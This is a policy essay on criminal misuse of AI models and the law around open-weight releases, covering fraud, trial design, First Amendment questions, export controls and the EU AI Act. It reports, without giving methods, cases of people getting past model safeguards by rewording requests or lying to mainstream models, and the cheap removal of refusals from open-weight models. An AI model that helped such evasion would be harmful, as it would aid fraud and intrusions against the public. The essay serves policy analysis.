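Fraud may be the most common criminal use of AI, but there is much less good evidence about it than about biology or hacking. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to run long scams in convincing everyday language with very little supervision. These could include "pig-butchering" schemes, in which a fraudster spends weeks gaining a victim's trust before proposing a fake investment. Saxe is making a forecast, not reporting a documented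 case.

AI could plausibly expand scams that rely on friendly conversations with strangers, because labour is a large cost of such scams. One person can keep up only so many conversations, while a model can hold thousands. A model without safeguards would help mainly with running the whole operation, because the company running a closed service might notice thousands of similar conversations and ban the account. It would help less with individual messages, since an ordinary chatbot will readily write friendly texts if nobody mentions the fraud.

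Existing defences also affect the marginal risk. The study of spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person) that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed did not address existing defences or provide evidence of marginal risk. Email filters can catch a suspicious message whether a person or a model wrote it, but they do not stop scams on dating apps or over the telephone. A useful study would measure the fraudster's cost per victim, including the cost of collecting the money, because counting convincing messages would miss most of what limits this crime.

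### Do people who are refused go elsewhere?

Opponents of restrictions often argue that a person refused by one tool will use another. If everyone did so without difficulty or delay, restricting one model would prevent nothing while an equally good one remained available. The documented cases offer only a rough test of this argument because most accounts don't record whether the person had tried other tools.

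| Case | Tool | Kind of tool | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot to kill the Queen, 2021 | Companion chatbot | Mainstream | Criminal case |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | ChatGPT | Mainstream | Police |
| Possible biological weapons work, disclosed in 2026 | Claude | Mainstream | CBS News |
| Break-ins at about 100 companies, 2026 | Claude Code and DeepSeek | Mainstream, with no reported removal of safeguards | Security researchers |
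| Ransomware operation, 2026 | Hosted commercial models | Mainstream | Attackers' exposed records |
| Question about destroying a skyscraper | "Uncensored" AI | Unrestricted | User's own claim |

In the clearest example of switching, defenders at Hugging Face moved to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to analyse an attack. They had urgent, lawful work, suitable computers and the skill to use them. The ransomware operator also had plenty of technical skill, but reworded requests rather than switching models. The hacker who combined Claude Code with DeepSeek may have been avoiding refusals or just saving money.

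These few cases suggest that people choose whatever takes the least effort, which for now is often lying to a mainstream model. The criminal chatbot that secretly relied on Grok fits this pattern, since its operator chose to get around a closed model's safeguards instead of running a model with its safeguards removed.

This could change as closed services improve their safeguards. In the tests by Fasano and colleagues, Claude already resisted simple tricks, although the hacker behind the 100 break-ins evidently got useful work out of Claude Code. If rewording requests stops working, more criminals will have a reason to switch to stripped models. In the invented example, if better safeguards cut successes with the closed chatbot from 14 to 11, the stripped model would add five successes over the chatbot instead of two, even though it had not improved.

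Switching to an unrestricted model also takes effort and resources, particularly if the model is too large for a home computer. A skilled gang can manage this more easily than an angry teenager who gives up after two refusals. Safeguards on closed models can therefore prevent some harm even when a determined criminal has an alternative. Measuring how much would require evidence about people who gave up, and they rarely appear in case reports.

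### What evidence would settle the dispute

A better trial would give one group only the internet, a second an ordinary model with its safeguards on, and a third the same model with its refusals removed. All three would attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as a crime, such as breaking into a practice network with active defences. Researchers would have to ensure that the ordinary model responded to these tasks as it would to real criminal requests, because otherwise its safeguards would not be triggered. Comparing the last two groups would measure what removing the safeguards adds, a comparison that neither biology trial attempted.

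Such a trial would have to be large if few people succeed. If 6% of one group succeeded, the trial would need roughly 350 people per group, or more than 1,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting twice that rate in another group. Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group. They also measured how far people got, which requires fewer participants but leaves more doubt about whether the gains lead to completed crimes.

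Police could find out which tools criminals choose, which trials can't show, by examining a random sample of computers seized in fraud and hacking cases. They could record which models the suspects used, whether anyone had altered them, and whether another service had refused first. The sample would need to be random because investigators are more likely to publicise cases in which AI played a striking part. Finding few models stripped of safeguards would support Lambert's view, but the case for controlling access to them would be much stronger if they were common and often used after a refusal elsewhere.

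Changes in closed services could provide another test. When a company tightens its safeguards or bans a criminal group, researchers could check whether the group's attacks stop, become less effective or continue with another model. Security companies already track many such groups, but they would need the AI company to tell them when the ban took effect.

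## What the law allows, at home and across borders

Better evidence about uplift would show which controls are worth having, but a control must also withstand legal challenge and be enforceable against the developer it targets. American courts may treat a limit on publishing weights as a limit on speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Even if they allow such limits, neither American nor European law can stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

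### Are weights speech?

Whether publishing weights counts as speech determines how much a government has to prove when someone challenges a restriction. If it is not speech, almost any sensible reason is enough. If it is partly speech and the law targets what the weights do, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which means the law must serve an important interest and burden expression no more than that interest requires. If the law targets speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

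During the NTIA's study of open models, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of such models. CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, said, more mildly, that the government may need to tailor its rules to satisfy the amendment. An article in Lawfare goes further, arguing that language models are themselves "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they make them from. On that view, laws restricting the models should face strict scrutiny. The article grants that the point is contestable and that some regulation would survive.

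Law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) make the opposing case in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They point out that no human writes a model's weights or can read them, so the weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that an audience be likely to understand it. They don't think a model's answers are its developer's speech either, since ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of a beetle that OpenAI's engineers have probably never thought about. They class models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech does, and they agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticize the government.

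They were defending a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models either to show that a model lacked certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions against their use. The governor vetoed it that September, so no court tested their defense of it.

Researchers study published weights to learn how models work, so the claim that nobody can read weights is a little too strong. A developer may publish weights partly for that purpose, and someone who removes a model's refusals may also mean it as a protest against corporate censorship. But a political motive does not exempt an act from the law. In 1968 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, because the government's reason for wanting people to keep their cards was unrelated to his message.

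### Encryption code and gun files

People who say that "code is speech" usually rely on three court cases from around 2000. The first two involved professors who wanted to publish encryption programs, which the government regulated as exports at the time. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals court in California held in 1999 that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to exchange ideas. The court left open whether the same was true of object code, the version that a computer runs. In *Junger*, another appeals court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The third case, *Corley*, concerned a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that programmers could communicate through either kind of code, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the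 ban targeted what the program did.

None of these cases ended with a lasting ruling that the government could not restrict code. The *Bernstein* court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. The *Junger* court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful, and the publisher in *Corley* lost.

A newer case makes the slogan harder to defend. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey ordered the company to stop in 2018, just after it had settled an earlier dispute. The state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

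In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Writing for the court, Judge Krause (2026) said the First Amendment does not cover code that only performs a function and has no expressive purpose or use. She borrowed an example from a law professor: robbing a bank may be the best way to teach someone how to rob one, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. She added that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the right to free speech. To decide whether the First Amendment covers particular code, a court should consider the code's technical form, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates.

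The court did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company lost because it never explained in its complaint what the files contained or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those details. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle when the First Amendment covers code, since the appeals courts now disagree.

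Weights would probably have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code under the Third Circuit's test. Rozenshtein (2024) had already argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A laboratory that publishes weights with a paper so that other scientists can examine them could point to an expressive use. That would be harder for someone who posts a compressed copy for people to run at home.

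The wording of the law would also matter a great deal. A limit on models that can break into computers targets a function, and would have a good chance of surviving even intermediate scrutiny. A ban on every "uncensored" model is riskier, because a model counts as uncensored if it writes things that other models refuse to write. If the law's stated purpose were to stop models from producing extremist opinions, for example, a court could well treat it as a restriction on content.

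### A license that a court might accept

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Regulators could then make rules without waiting for the courts to decide, and the system would have a better chance of surviving if courts later ruled that weights are speech.

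American judges are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. The protections they expect come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that licensed films. The Court required the board to decide quickly and, if it wanted to stop a film, to prove its case in court, where a judge had to rule promptly. Officials also need definite standards, so that they cannot refuse permission because they dislike the publisher. The *Bernstein* majority objected to the encryption license partly because it lacked safeguards of this kind.

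Speed would be the difficult part for AI. A film board can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing a model for dangerous biological or hacking abilities takes weeks, and specialists may disagree about the results. The government would want the weights kept private until all appeals ended, because it could not undo a release. Meanwhile, the developer would lose sales every month, and rivals might already have overtaken its model. The Senate's draft bill leaves it to the developer to challenge a blocked release in federal court, whereas *Freedman* put the burden on the censor.

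Federal regulation of open-weight models faces legal limits besides free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. An agency that acts without a new law from Congress is particularly vulnerable to legal challenge. Since 2024, federal judges have had to interpret unclear statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency's reading, so officials who stretch an old law to cover weights cannot count on a court to agree.

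### Why export rules missed published weights

Officials have more freedom in export control. Cremean (2026) argues in a law-journal article that courts generally uphold the government's export decisions, though open-source AI complicates this. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the main export statute from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, but constitutional claims remain possible.

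In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the first rule controlling exports of model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export such weights to the most restricted group of countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or a close ally could store them, and only in data centers that met strict security standards.

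The rule exempted every model whose weights were public. One reason was that American export law has long exempted published information, on the theory that a government cannot usefully control what anyone can already read. The department also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks at the time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes a second exemption, for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. This was sound, since a buyer refused the closed model could download a better one. But each stronger open release, including a Chinese one, would have exempted more American closed models.

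The rule never took full effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the policy, dates the start of the rule's repeal to May 2025. That month, two days before companies had to begin complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

The exemption for published information is a policy choice, and the department has narrowed it before. Encryption software has its own conditions, and since 2020 gun files ready to load into a 3D printer have needed a license even to be posted on the open internet. The department could write a similar exception for the weights of dangerous models. A developer would presumably challenge it with the arguments from *Bernstein*, and the government would reply with the arguments from New Jersey.

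### Where export controls can still work

In June 2026 the Commerce Department again applied export controls to closed models, this time by letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

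The order's legal basis was shaky. It treated using a model over the internet as a controlled release of technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had until then consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives neither the technology nor the source code. The law firm also notes that the order did not identify which controlled products the models were supposedly needed to develop or make, though the legal definition of "technology" includes that link.

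An order like this works only because the company still holds the weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Existing law suggests where some of these might be.

Chips are the most obvious point of control. A developer needs thousands of advanced processors to train a leading model, and the United States can bar companies from selling them to China. This may delay the next open-weight model but does not affect those already published. Unpublished weights are another possible point of control, since sending them abroad can count as an export, as sending a blueprint does. American cloud companies could also refuse to rent computing power to foreign developers for training, though it is unclear whether the government could treat remote use as an export. All of these controls apply before publication, and their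 main target would be a foreign developer that depends on American technology.

Export controls on a foreign developer do not stop it from releasing models. Z.AI has been on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license, since January 2025, and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Americans can still download these models because the list restricts only what they send to the company. A commentary in Just Security concludes that export controls on open-source models themselves would probably be porous and would reduce US innovation and influence. It recommends judging the risk of each model and choosing how to release it accordingly, which works only if the developer is willing to do so.

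### What the EU excuses, and for whom

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. The Act does not require a license before publication.

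Open-source developers are excused from the first two duties but not from the last two. Those outside the EU are also excused from appointing a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer loses the exemption if its license requires users above a certain size to make a separate agreement. Some Chinese developers have recently added such terms, according to a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

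The exemption does not apply at all to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft has little effect when anyone can download the weights.

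Counting operations can miss capable models. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight in use for each token of training data. Many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. A model that has 750 billion weights but uses 40 billion at a time, and trains on 28 trillion tokens, would take 6 × (4 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>) operations, or about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its abilities or its number of users, but somebody has to notice it first, and by then the weights may be public.

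Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the developer of a new model only if the change used more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and even then is responsible only for the change. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than that. The House committees put the computing cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars, while training a model of that kind costs millions.

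| Who | What the AI Act asks of them |
|---|---|
| Original developer of an open-source model | Copyright policy and training summary, plus the risk duties if the model poses systemic risk |
| Someone who retrains it with more than a third of the original computing | A developer's duties, limited to the change |
| Someone who removes its refusals cheaply and republishes it | No duties as a model developer |
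| Company that builds a product on it | Duties for the product, depending on its use |
| Person who runs it privately at home | None |

Most safety-stripped models belong in the third row. The makers of undressing tools now face the separate ban that took effect in December, but the maker of a stripped chatbot mostly escapes the Act. The original developer of a model with systemic risk should have considered beforehand how easily others could alter it, but the Act does not clearly make that developer responsible for what others later do to it.

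By late 2026 most of these rules were in force. The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

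The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. An order against a closed model would work much as the American order to Anthropic did, but one against an open-weight model would remove only the copies that the developer and European hosts control. A fine would also be hard to collect from a Chinese company that gives its models away and has no office or paying customers in Europe.

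### Barring Chinese models from government work

Some American politicians want to control who uses Chinese models. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department to ban Chinese models from government agencies and their contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He warned that the models might contain backdoors that an audit would miss.

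On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, similarly recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendation followed an investigation that began in April, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Their 12 recommendations also include an American program to build open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

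The chairs' main concern is dependence on China. They compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. A purchasing rule suits that problem well. The government can write conditions into its own contracts without restricting what anyone publishes, so the free-speech questions are much easier. The rule could also affect products sold outside government, because a software company with some federal customers may not want to maintain two versions.

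It would still be hard to enforce. The committees observe that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without revealing where it came from. A contractor might use a Chinese model without knowing it. The bill of materials is meant to help, but it works only if every supplier in the chain is honest and well informed.

The recommendation would not affect a private user who runs a stripped copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server and has no federal contract or power station. The copy would remain on the same repositories, because a purchasing rule does not require hosts to remove it. The House report describes misuse that such a rule would not address. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek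 model.

A wider ban could cover sales to the public, as in 2024, when the Commerce Department barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. But that ban did not penalize people who kept using the copies they had. Punishing private possession of a foreign model would go further, and would again raise the speech question, this time about the right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, the government would have to reconcile a ban on downloading Chinese ones with that ruling.

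Business customers are resisting even the narrower limits. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). According to MacCarthy, Nvidia and an association of smaller technology companies had already campaigned against restrictions on Chinese models, which some administration officials had suggested they would impose in retaliation for alleged distillation.

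An agreement with China could cover the companies that publish the models, because Beijing has legal power over them. Beijing could require Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba to test a model before release, or forbid the release, which a purchasing rule cannot do. The United States and China have discussed AI at the highest level but have announced no common rule on publishing weights.
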